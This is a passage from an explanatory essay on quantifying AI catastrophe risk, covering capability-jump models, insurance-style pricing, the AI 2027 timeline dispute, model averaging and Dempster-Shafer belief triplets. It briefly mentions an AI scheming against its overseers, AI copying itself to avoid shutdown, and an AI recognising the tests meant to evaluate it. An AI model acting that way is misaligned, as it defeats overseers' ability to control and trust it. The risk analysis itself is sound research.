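The calculation assumes a lognormal distribution for the waiting time. Past forecasting errors vary too much to settle how large the shift should be. The virology result arrived within months, when the forecast was more than five years, and the near-top FrontierMath score took about one year, when the forecast was about five. The medians of several one-year benchmark forecasts needed almost no correction. Halving the expected wait is therefore a moderate adjustment for a forecast several years ahead, but too large for a one-year forecast by people who already expect rapid progress. It could also correct for errors that forecasters have already fixed, as Todd says he had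 done with both of his by the end of 2025.

The case for shifting forecasts towards faster progress is strongest for benchmark scores. The record on practical effects is mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far, and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. For practical effects, a wider distribution with the same centre is easier to defend. In a biological risk estimate, an analyst could forecast an earlier date for a test result but widen the forecast of how much an AI that achieves it would help an attacker.

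### Conditional questions about unfamiliar worlds

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use forecasts of human extinction from AI to guide policy. The biological forecasts concern a smaller harm, but forecasters must still imagine a world with AI that does not yet exist, then judge the probability of an extremely rare event in it. They may forget to account for other differences in that world, such as better defences or many more capable attackers. AI models may be no better at this. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters.

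A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead readers who take it as a claim about cause and effect. Early success on the virology test might go together with more epidemics partly because both are more likely if AI improves quickly in general. The total probability of harm should include such connections, but the forecast does not show that preventing AI from passing this one test would bring the risk back to 0.3%. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI models distinguish conditional relationships from causal ones, since researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

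The harm forecasts would take far too long to check against real events. The chance of ten years with no such epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. The objection is therefore a good reason to give P(H given C) a wide distribution and to distrust small differences, such as the one between 1.25% and 1.5%.

An expert who gives a single unconditional probability, such as 0.3%, still makes assumptions about future AI, but nobody else can see them. Because the institute asked about capabilities separately, the o3 result exposed a large mistake within months. Forecasters can also choose conditions and outcomes with fewer steps between them. For example, a trial can answer how many novices would succeed in the laboratory if AI passed a certain test. Each such answer reduces how much of the path from test score to epidemic they have to guess.

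## Models that include the jump as a random event

In the biological forecasts, AI either has a capability or lacks it. But over several years, AI may gain the capability partway through, in a jump. The risk then depends on the date of the jump, which a model can treat as random.

### A jump at an unknown date

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm happens at a rate of 0.1% a year before a jump and 2% a year after it, and that the jump arrives at a rate λ of 0.2 a year. The chance that the jump arrives in any short period is then 0.2 times the period's length in years, no matter how long people have already waited.

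The chance that the jump has still not arrived after t years is e^(−λt). Summing this over a period of T years gives the expected time before the jump, and the rest of the period is the expected time after it. For three years:

time before = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ = (1 − e^(−0.6)) / 0.2 ≈ 2.26 years

time after = 3 − 2.26 = 0.74 years

risk ≈ 2.26 × 0.1% + 0.74 × 2% ≈ 0.2% + 1.5% = 1.7%

Strictly, the last line gives the expected number of harms, but when the risk is this small, that is almost the same as the probability of at least one harm. Without a possible jump, the risk would be 0.3%.

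A jump with this rate takes an average of 1/λ, or five years, to arrive. An analyst who used that average as a point estimate would place the jump after the three-year period and report 0.3%, missing more than four fifths of the risk.

| Arrival rate of the jump (per year) | Chance of a jump within three years | Expected time after the jump | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.3% |
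| 0.01 | 3% | 0.04 years | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.41 years | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.74 years | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.45 years | 3.0% |
| Jump has already happened | 100% | 3 years | 5.8% |

The historical record could not distinguish between annual rates of 1% and 10% for a broad jump, and in this model those rates give three-year risks of 0.4% and 1.1%. With an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, the three-year risk is about 1.7%. Doubling the harm rate before the jump raises it to 1.9%, doubling the arrival rate raises it to 2.6%, and doubling the harm rate after the jump raises it to 3.1%. Doubling the period to six years has a larger effect, raising the risk to 5.1%, because a longer period makes a jump more likely and leaves more time after it.

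Uncertainty about the arrival rate slightly lowers the total risk. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.39, its average is still 0.2, but the risk is 1.5% instead of 1.7%. A jump can arrive only once, so raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.39 adds less risk than lowering it from 0.2 to 0.01 removes.

The calculation also assumes the harm rate never falls after the jump. If defenders caught up one year after the jump and brought the harm rate back to 0.1%, the three-year risk would fall to 1.0%.

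### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Someone has to supply the harm rates, but most AI disasters have no past cases to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the rates from insurers, an idea borrowed from a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In one scenario from that exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers have to estimate their losses from the attack, though nothing like it has ever happened.

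In the proposed version for AI, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that nobody has thought of before. A separate group of underwriters, the people who set the terms of insurance, then estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The organisers add these figures to the estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publish the result and commission another story. They continue until another round would cost more than it is worth.

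To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a Lévy process. This is a random process whose changes in separate periods are independent and, for periods of equal length, follow the same distribution. It can move smoothly, in jumps or both. Theirs has the form

X(t) = αt + σW(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second is continuous random variation. The terms in brackets are the losses from individual disasters, and N(t), the number of disasters up to time t, is random. If a type of disaster arrives at rate λ and costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. For example, a $40 billion disaster that happens once in 200 years adds $200 million a year. Lévy processes can be added together, so underwriters can price one kind of disaster at a time.

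The jumps in this process are disasters. A capability jump would instead change the rate at which disasters arrive, which a Lévy process keeps fixed. The three-year example is not a Lévy process because its harm rate rises from 0.1% to 2% partway through. To include a capability jump, an analyst would have to ask the underwriters for two rates per story, one for AI that stays on trend and one for AI that jumps, and then let a random event switch all the stories from the first rate to the second.

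Carpenter and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new technique or AI crosses a capability threshold, and that disasters in one sector can set off others. But they think a constant rate may suit an AI system that is scheming against its overseers, since it would try to act unpredictably. Such a system might also prefer harms that nobody has imagined, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

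Some models let disasters cluster. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a self-exciting process, in which each harmful event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. If each event triggers 0.5 others on average, an original event leads to an average of two events, counting itself. At 0.9 the average is ten, and at one or more the cascade may never die out. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, apply this to AI agents in finance that all run on the same model. A fault in that model hits every agent at once, so adding agents does not spread the risk. Their numbers are illustrative too.

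*Dark Speculation* compares its method mathematically with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate. If the analyst notices a share π of the imagined risk, their estimate of the expected loss is too low by (1 − π)λξ. In the $40 billion example, an analyst who noticed a fifth of the risk would understate the expected loss by $160 million a year. The formula measures this gap from the underwriters' own estimate rather than the true expected loss, and it assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. That assumption is especially hard to establish for a disaster that has never happened.

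The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating the size of a loss than for estimating its frequency. Insurers mainly report how much they would lose, which they can work out from their policies and the buildings near the bomb, and they do not have to estimate how often such bombs go off. For AI, the frequency is at least as uncertain as the damage, and Carpenter and colleagues do not estimate either one for any AI scenario.

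Separating the writers from the underwriters offers some protection against vivid stories, since the underwriters can read about the end of the world and still judge it extremely unlikely. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate* (August 2026), Carpenter called on the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Thresholds and heavy tails

When disasters differ greatly in size, the average loss ξ may be impossible to estimate. Suppose every disaster costs at least $1 million, and the chance of one costing more than y million dollars is 1/y. Half of all disasters cost less than $2 million. If no disaster can cost more than $1 billion, the average is $7.9 million, and if the limit is $1 trillion, the average is $14.8 million. Every tenfold increase in the limit adds $2.3 million to the average, and without a limit the average is infinite.

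This is an extreme heavy tail. From a hundred past disasters drawn from this distribution, we could estimate the typical loss fairly well but could hardly estimate the average at all. The proofs in *Dark Speculation* exclude such cases by assuming that the average loss is finite.

A capability jump might itself produce a heavy tail, according to Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Perrier's model has a control parameter α, which could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks, and a critical value α_c. Below the critical value, the AI system stays in a safe state and there is no loss. Above it, the system moves to a different state, and the loss L grows as a power of the distance beyond the threshold:

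L = C × (α − α_c)^q

A loss greater than y therefore requires α to exceed the threshold by a certain amount:

P(L > y) = P(α > α_c + (y/C)^(1/q))

If this were right, anyone who could measure α could estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having seen one. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail, meaning their probability falls only as a power of their size, as in the 1/y example.

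That conclusion depends on the distribution of α. In one of Perrier's cases, the new state grows with the square root of the distance beyond the threshold and the loss is the square of the state, so q = 1 and the loss is proportional to the distance. The losses then have a heavy tail if α does, but if α follows a bell curve, very large losses are extremely rare. Either way, the threshold makes many of the losses zero but does not make the tail heavier.

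The proof also contains a different version, in which the loss is enormous just above the threshold and falls as α rises further. In that version the tail is heavy even if α follows a bell curve, because α only has to land very close to the threshold to produce an enormous loss. But a system that has barely crossed the threshold would then do more damage than one far beyond it, which is strange for a model of AI capability. Perrier's proof switches between the two versions. At the start, the distance beyond the threshold shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but by the end it grows with the loss.

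| Part of the account | Basis |
|---|---|
| No loss below the threshold | Assumption |
| Loss follows a power law above it | Assumption, taken from the mathematics of sudden transitions |
| α can become arbitrarily large, with a heavy tail | Assumption |
| The losses then have a heavy tail | Follows from these assumptions |
| AI systems behave this way | No data |

The paper's closest thing to evidence is research showing that the average error of AI models follows power laws as they grow. Those curves are smooth, so they do not indicate a threshold. The training runs that split into two clusters, one with an ability and one without it, are better evidence of sudden change, but they concern skill at narrow tasks, not damage.

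An analyst can still use a heavy tail as a precaution. It then makes sense to report how the expected loss changes with the largest loss the model allows, since that limit may determine most of the expected loss.

### The growth curve in AI 2027

A jump can also come from a curve that gets steadily steeper. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a company whose AI takes over its AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match humans generally, although their median forecasts were later. An accompanying statistical model forecast when an AI system would be able to do all the coding that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

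The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long tasks take skilled people. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 this horizon was about 15 minutes, and the model's central estimate was that it would double in 4.5 months.

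The question is what happens to the later doublings. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave about as much weight to a second curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. With a first doubling time T₀ and a reduction of a per doubling, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, this approaches T₀/a, which is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite at that point. The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. One required 1.5 months and another ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, and ignoring any help from AI in developing better AI, the two curves give these waiting times:

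| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

A large disagreement about the required horizon matters a great deal on the exponential curve but very little on the accelerating curve, where even a requirement of 1,000 years adds only a year to the shortest wait.

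The choice of growth curve can change a risk estimate by changing when the jump happens. Suppose the jump in the three-year example happens when AI reaches a time horizon of 1.5 months. The risk is 0.3% on the exponential curve, where this happens after the three years end, and 1.4% on the accelerating curve, where it happens seven months before they end. Weighting the curves equally gives an estimate of 0.8%, which doesn't match the risk on either curve.

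### The dispute over the curve

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code and showed that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026.

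But the simulation fixed the reduction at 10%. With a reduction of 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 20%, after less than 23. The forecasters drew many other inputs from distributions, so the spread of their results seemed to reflect all the uncertainty, even though one of the most influential inputs was fixed. They later gave that input a distribution too.

The forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, replies in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI improves, then a much weaker system must have slower doublings, and the whole curve moves to a later date. This is a fair defence of the curve, but it means an analyst who varies one input must also vary the other.

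The main argument for acceleration is that exponential growth never reaches an infinite time horizon. METR defines the horizon by how long people take to do tasks, so an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one. If such a system is ever built, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a one-year horizon to two years may require less new learning than going from one minute to two.

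titotal doubts the second argument, since AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The first argument is stronger, but it says little about timing. Growth could stay exponential for years and bend only near the end. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, made rough judgements of how much easier long tasks get, and they implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling at short horizons and 30% at long ones. A constant 10% is therefore too fast at first and too slow later, even by his own account.

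Time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, but past data cannot show whether this reflects an accelerating curve, a move to a faster exponential or a temporary gain from a new kind of training. Both sides agree that the faster growth is weak evidence for the particular curve in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, has also asked whether the model should instead give new approaches to AI a certain chance per year of changing the slope. The jump would then be a random event again, as in the three-year example.

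### How the forecasts moved

The group has revised its model several times. Correcting the errors that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller changes, moved the median date for superhuman coders from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability that they arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing one piece of faulty code accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

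A new model followed in December 2025. With median inputs, the old one had reached superhuman coders in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the date at December 2031, still with an accelerating curve. This time most of the five-year delay had other causes:

| Change in the December 2025 model | Approximate delay |
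|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Updated inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments also need computing power | 1 year |

The choice of curve still mattered as much as all four changes together. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with an exponential and kept his other inputs, his forecast for full automation of coding moved from 2029 to 2034. But when he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the exponential gave 2030, only a year after the accelerating curve. The choice of curve matters more than the other inputs when the current doubling time is long, because acceleration then has more time to build up.

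The December model also estimates whether, once AI has taken over AI research, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. This estimate assumes no extra computing power and improvements only in how well AI chooses research directions. In the 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long. For example, if the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take just over three years in the old model and 26 years in the new one.

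The new model has a distribution for this ratio, so a runaway acceleration is now one possible random outcome. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as quickly as in the 2027 model. That 17% rises to 35% among the simulations where superhuman coders arrive in 2027. An analyst who sampled the arrival date and the later speed independently would therefore underestimate the chance of a jump that is both early and fast.

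In 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to the full automation of coding, and disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different dates. The group now favours extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that engineers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

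This method is less sensitive to the shape of the curve but more sensitive to today's measurement. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible speed-up. With that starting value, the same calculation gives 44 months.

The 2026 update adds a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and each forecaster chooses how to weight the three. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favored their existing views. The methods also feed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, so any mistake in that model would affect all three.

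These dates are based on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so any risk estimate that uses them also needs to be adjusted for it.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Several people had reviewed the 2027 model before publication, and it still contained errors that shifted its median by two years. Any estimate carries some chance of this kind. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the harm and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

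P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The published figure is only P(X given A). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument for the 1.7% estimate is wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The corrected estimate is

0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.5% + 0.5% = 2.0%

The correction is modest here because the original estimate was already fairly high, but it matters much more for very low estimates. With the same two numbers, a calculated risk of one in a million becomes about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering that figure would require better reasons to trust the argument, or to think the risk is low even if the argument fails, rather than a more precise calculation.

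Both of the new numbers are hard to justify. The 10% should depend on how new the method is and how many people have tried to find flaws in it. The history of the AI 2027 model suggests that 10% is not too high for a first version, although one model is not enough to establish an error rate. The 5% is even harder to justify because it estimates the risk without the best available argument. It could come from a simpler model, a survey or the record of similar technologies.

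The correction can also lower an estimate. If the risk were only 0.5% when the argument is wrong, the 1.7% would become 1.6%. Lifland makes this sort of correction informally when he moves his December 2025 median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the 2027 model's output, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought it had been right. A later median lowers the estimated risk for the next few years, but he also moved the late end of his range from 2062 to 2085, which shows how much of his uncertainty lies outside the model.

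### Averaging over several models

The correction divides the possibilities into one argument and everything else. When analysts have several explicit models, they can use Bayesian model averaging. The combined estimate is

P(X) = w₁ × P(X given model 1) + w₂ × P(X given model 2) + …

The models' weights add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how plausible the model seemed beforehand, multiplied by the probability it gave to what was later observed. A model therefore gains weight if it repeatedly gives higher probabilities than the other models to what happens. Jackson and colleagues recommend the approach for AI risk and point to its use in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting.

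Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and on each of 20 days one gives a probability of 70% to the weather that occurs while the other gives 50%. The better model ends up with 99.9% of the weight.

Nothing similar exists for AI risk. Two versions of the three-year example, with jump rates of 0.2 and 0.01 a year, give risks of 1.7% and 0.4%, which average to 1.0% if the versions are weighted equally. The probability of three years passing without the harm is 98.3% under the first model and 99.6% under the second, so if that happens, the weight on the first model falls from 50% to 49.7%. It would take decades without a catastrophe to tell the two apart, and by then AI would have changed so much that neither model would still apply.

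Watching for jumps is more informative than waiting for harm. One year without a jump lowers the first model's weight from 50% to 45%, while a jump in that year would raise it to 95%. The AI Futures Project similarly checked its original scenario and found that progress has gone at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Results like this can help set the weights on different growth curves, but not on different harm rates before and after a jump, so those weights remain a matter of judgement.

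Averaging also covers only the models on the list. If they are all wrong in the same way, new data will only shift weight towards the least bad one. An analyst can therefore apply the correction for a mistaken argument to the average as well. If there is a 10% chance that neither version of the example is adequate, and the risk in that case is 5%, the estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.4%.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that give different estimates of a risk can still be useful if they agree on which measures would reduce it most. The two versions of the example differ on this. With a jump rate of 0.2, halving the harm rate after the jump removes 0.7 percentage points of risk, and halving the rate before it removes 0.1. With a jump rate of 0.01, the reductions are 0.04 and 0.15 points, so halving the rate before the jump helps more. An analyst who gives the two versions equal weight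 should still prepare mainly for the world after the jump, because the possible reduction in risk there is much larger.

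## Belief and plausibility instead of a single probability

Averaging over several models produces one probability, even when the weights are mostly guesses, and that probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers ask experts three things: what the probability of an AI catastrophe is, popularly called P(doom); how strong the evidence is that it will happen; and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

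### A die with three hidden faces

Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could have anything on them. Lohn uses this die to separate three quantities:

Belief = faces known to have a star = 1/6

Plausibility = faces that could have a star = 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6

Probability estimate = share of stars among the faces seen = 1/3

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome, here 1 − 2/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. If all six faces were visible, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

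The terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s. To apply it to AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with

p = C / (C + N)

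For the die this gives 1/3, on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Another way to convert is the pignistic transform, which divides the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes and would give the star 1/6 + 1/4, or 42%. *Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013) mentions this transform and alternatives to it.

### Different evidence behind the same 25%

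Two very different triplets both give a probability of 0.25 by Lohn's formula:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

An expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is unlikely, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. More research could change the second expert's mind completely.

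The 25% comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%, a 250-fold gap. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

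The researchers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap is not typical. In the institute's larger, earlier tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38% (80,000 Hours, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024).

Lohn points out that two people can hold identical Belief in catastrophe even when their probabilities differ 250-fold. A sceptic's triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned expert's triplet of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Both would assign catastrophe a Belief of 0.0005 and disagree only about how strong the case against it is.

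The actual participants probably disagreed about both. The concerned group argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, while the sceptics stressed that the world usually changes slowly. Unlike the concerned group, the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but they would have changed their minds after seeing AI demonstrate dangerous capabilities. Nobody asked either group for triplets, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from ignorance.

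Triplets might show where the disagreement lies without reducing it. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

### Combining two experts

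Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other, then sorts the products by the outcomes that both parts allow. For example, the product of one triplet's certainty in catastrophe and the other's ignorance counts toward catastrophe, because ignorance leaves both outcomes open.

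| First expert | Second expert | In common | High ignorance | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Catastrophe | Ignorance | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Ignorance | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Nothing (conflict) | 0 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Nothing (conflict) | 0 | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 |
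| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0 | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 |
| Ignorance | Ignorance | Ignorance | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0 |

(The two pairings of ignorance with no catastrophe are zero in both cases.)

With high ignorance, the products for catastrophe add up to 0.32 and the combined triplet is [0.32, 0, 0.68]. The combined belief in catastrophe is higher than either expert's because each has a separate reason to expect it and neither has a reason against it.

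With high conflict, 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29 of the weight falls on pairs that contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29:

Belief in catastrophe = 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042

Belief in no catastrophe = 0.68 / 0.71 = 0.958

No ignorance remains, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. A popular alternative, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance instead. It gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

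The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of 32% or 4.2%, depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. An analyst who has only the 15% and 20% can't tell which Belief applies.

Both rules also require the experts to have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, combining their estimates counts those papers twice. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which for two equally trusted experts multiplies the square roots of their matching figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], pooling gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], while Dempster's rule gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Dempster's rule reduces the ignorance from 70% to 50%, which is unjustified if the second expert added no new evidence. AI risk experts share most of their evidence, so pooling is usually the safer choice.

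Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when conflict is extreme. In 1986 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the example of two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their beliefs in it to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain.

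The inputs are partly at fault, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. Lohn allows an analyst to discount experts who are not fully reliable. If each doctor is 95% reliable, the analyst multiplies their figures by 0.95 and assigns the other 5% to ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 48% each and the tumour about 1%. Including a little ignorance in every triplet prevents the worst results, but Lohn acknowledges an important shortcoming, which is that there are several rules and they give such different answers.

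### A capability that may appear suddenly

The triplet suits questions about capability jumps, where most of the evidence is missing. Suppose an analyst asks whether AI will jump within a year to the level at which each step of the three-step attack succeeds 80% of the time. A few past jumps are evidence for such a jump, and smooth trends and failed tests are evidence against it. An illustrative triplet is [0.02, 0.38, 0.60], which gives a Belief of 2%, a Plausibility of 62% and, by Lohn's formula, a probability of 5%.

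The attack succeeds 51.2% of the time after a jump and 0.1% of the time without one. If Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities of a jump, the chance that the attack succeeds is between

0.02 × 51.2% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 1.1%

and

0.62 × 51.2% + 0.38 × 0.1% = 31.8%

The 5% figure alone would give 2.7%, and nobody could tell from it that the available evidence allows a risk twelve times as high.

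Now suppose the analyst learns that the AI system may have recognised the tests that supplied half of the evidence against a jump. That half becomes ignorance, so the triplet changes to [0.02, 0.19, 0.79]. Belief stays at 2%, because nothing new supports a jump, but Plausibility rises to 81% and the probability to 9.5%.

Belief and Plausibility can't always be interpreted as limits on a probability. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail after an analyst combines conflicting sources, and *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013) reports that Shafer himself resisted it. The interpretation is more reasonable when the triplet comes from one analyst, as it does here.

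### Probability boxes

A triplet applies to a yes-or-no question, but a risk model also needs quantities such as the number of attacks and the damage from each. An analyst can represent these with a probability box, or p-box. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) defines a p-box with two cumulative curves, which show the probability that a quantity is no higher than each possible value. The p-box contains every distribution whose curve lies between the two, whereas a Monte Carlo simulation normally requires the analyst to choose one curve.

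Suppose an analyst knows only the maximum and median of two inputs. There will be at most 100 successful attacks next year, with a median of 10, and the average damage per attack will be at most $10 million, with a median of $1 million. The total loss can exceed $100 million only if both inputs are above their medians. Each has a 50% chance of that, so if they are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are. The chance of a loss above $100 million is therefore between 0% and 25%.

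If the analyst doesn't know how the inputs are related, the Fréchet inequalities give the limits. For two events with probabilities a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both happen) ≤ min(a, b)

With a = b = 0.5, the chance that both inputs are above their medians is between 0% and 50%. The chance of a loss above $100 million could therefore be as high as 50%, twice the limit under independence. Repeating the calculation for every size of loss gives the p-box for the total.

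The same inequalities extend to the three-step attack. Each step has an average success rate of 17%, so the attack's success rate must be between 0% and 17%. This range contains the correct answer, 5.2%. Assuming independence gives 0.49%, which is too low. An analyst who knows that success at one step never makes the others less likely can raise the lower limit to 0.49%.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applied p-boxes to a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. With independent inputs, the chance of a loss above 3 million was between 0% and 47.7%. Leaving the relationship between disease risk and test accuracy unknown raised the upper limit to 52.5%. The increase is small because the inputs were already vague. Ordinary simulations with one precise distribution per input produced a median loss of about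 1.4 million whatever the dependence, so they gave little sign that the upper limit had risen.

The method requires a lot of computation for large models. Iskandar divides each input's distribution into slices and checks every combination, and 20 inputs with five slices each would have about 95 trillion combinations. Checking only a sample of them would make the method practical but somewhat less accurate.

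### Wide ranges and the Bayesian objection

A range from 0% to 52.5% may seem useless, and Lohn's triplet with 99.6% ignorance is even less informative. Plausibility is close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has studied, so ranking risks by it would put the least-studied ones first. Lohn expects alarmingly high Plausibility figures to motivate stronger policy, but they should first motivate research. Analysts can narrow a range by adding facts they can defend, such as the direction of a dependence.

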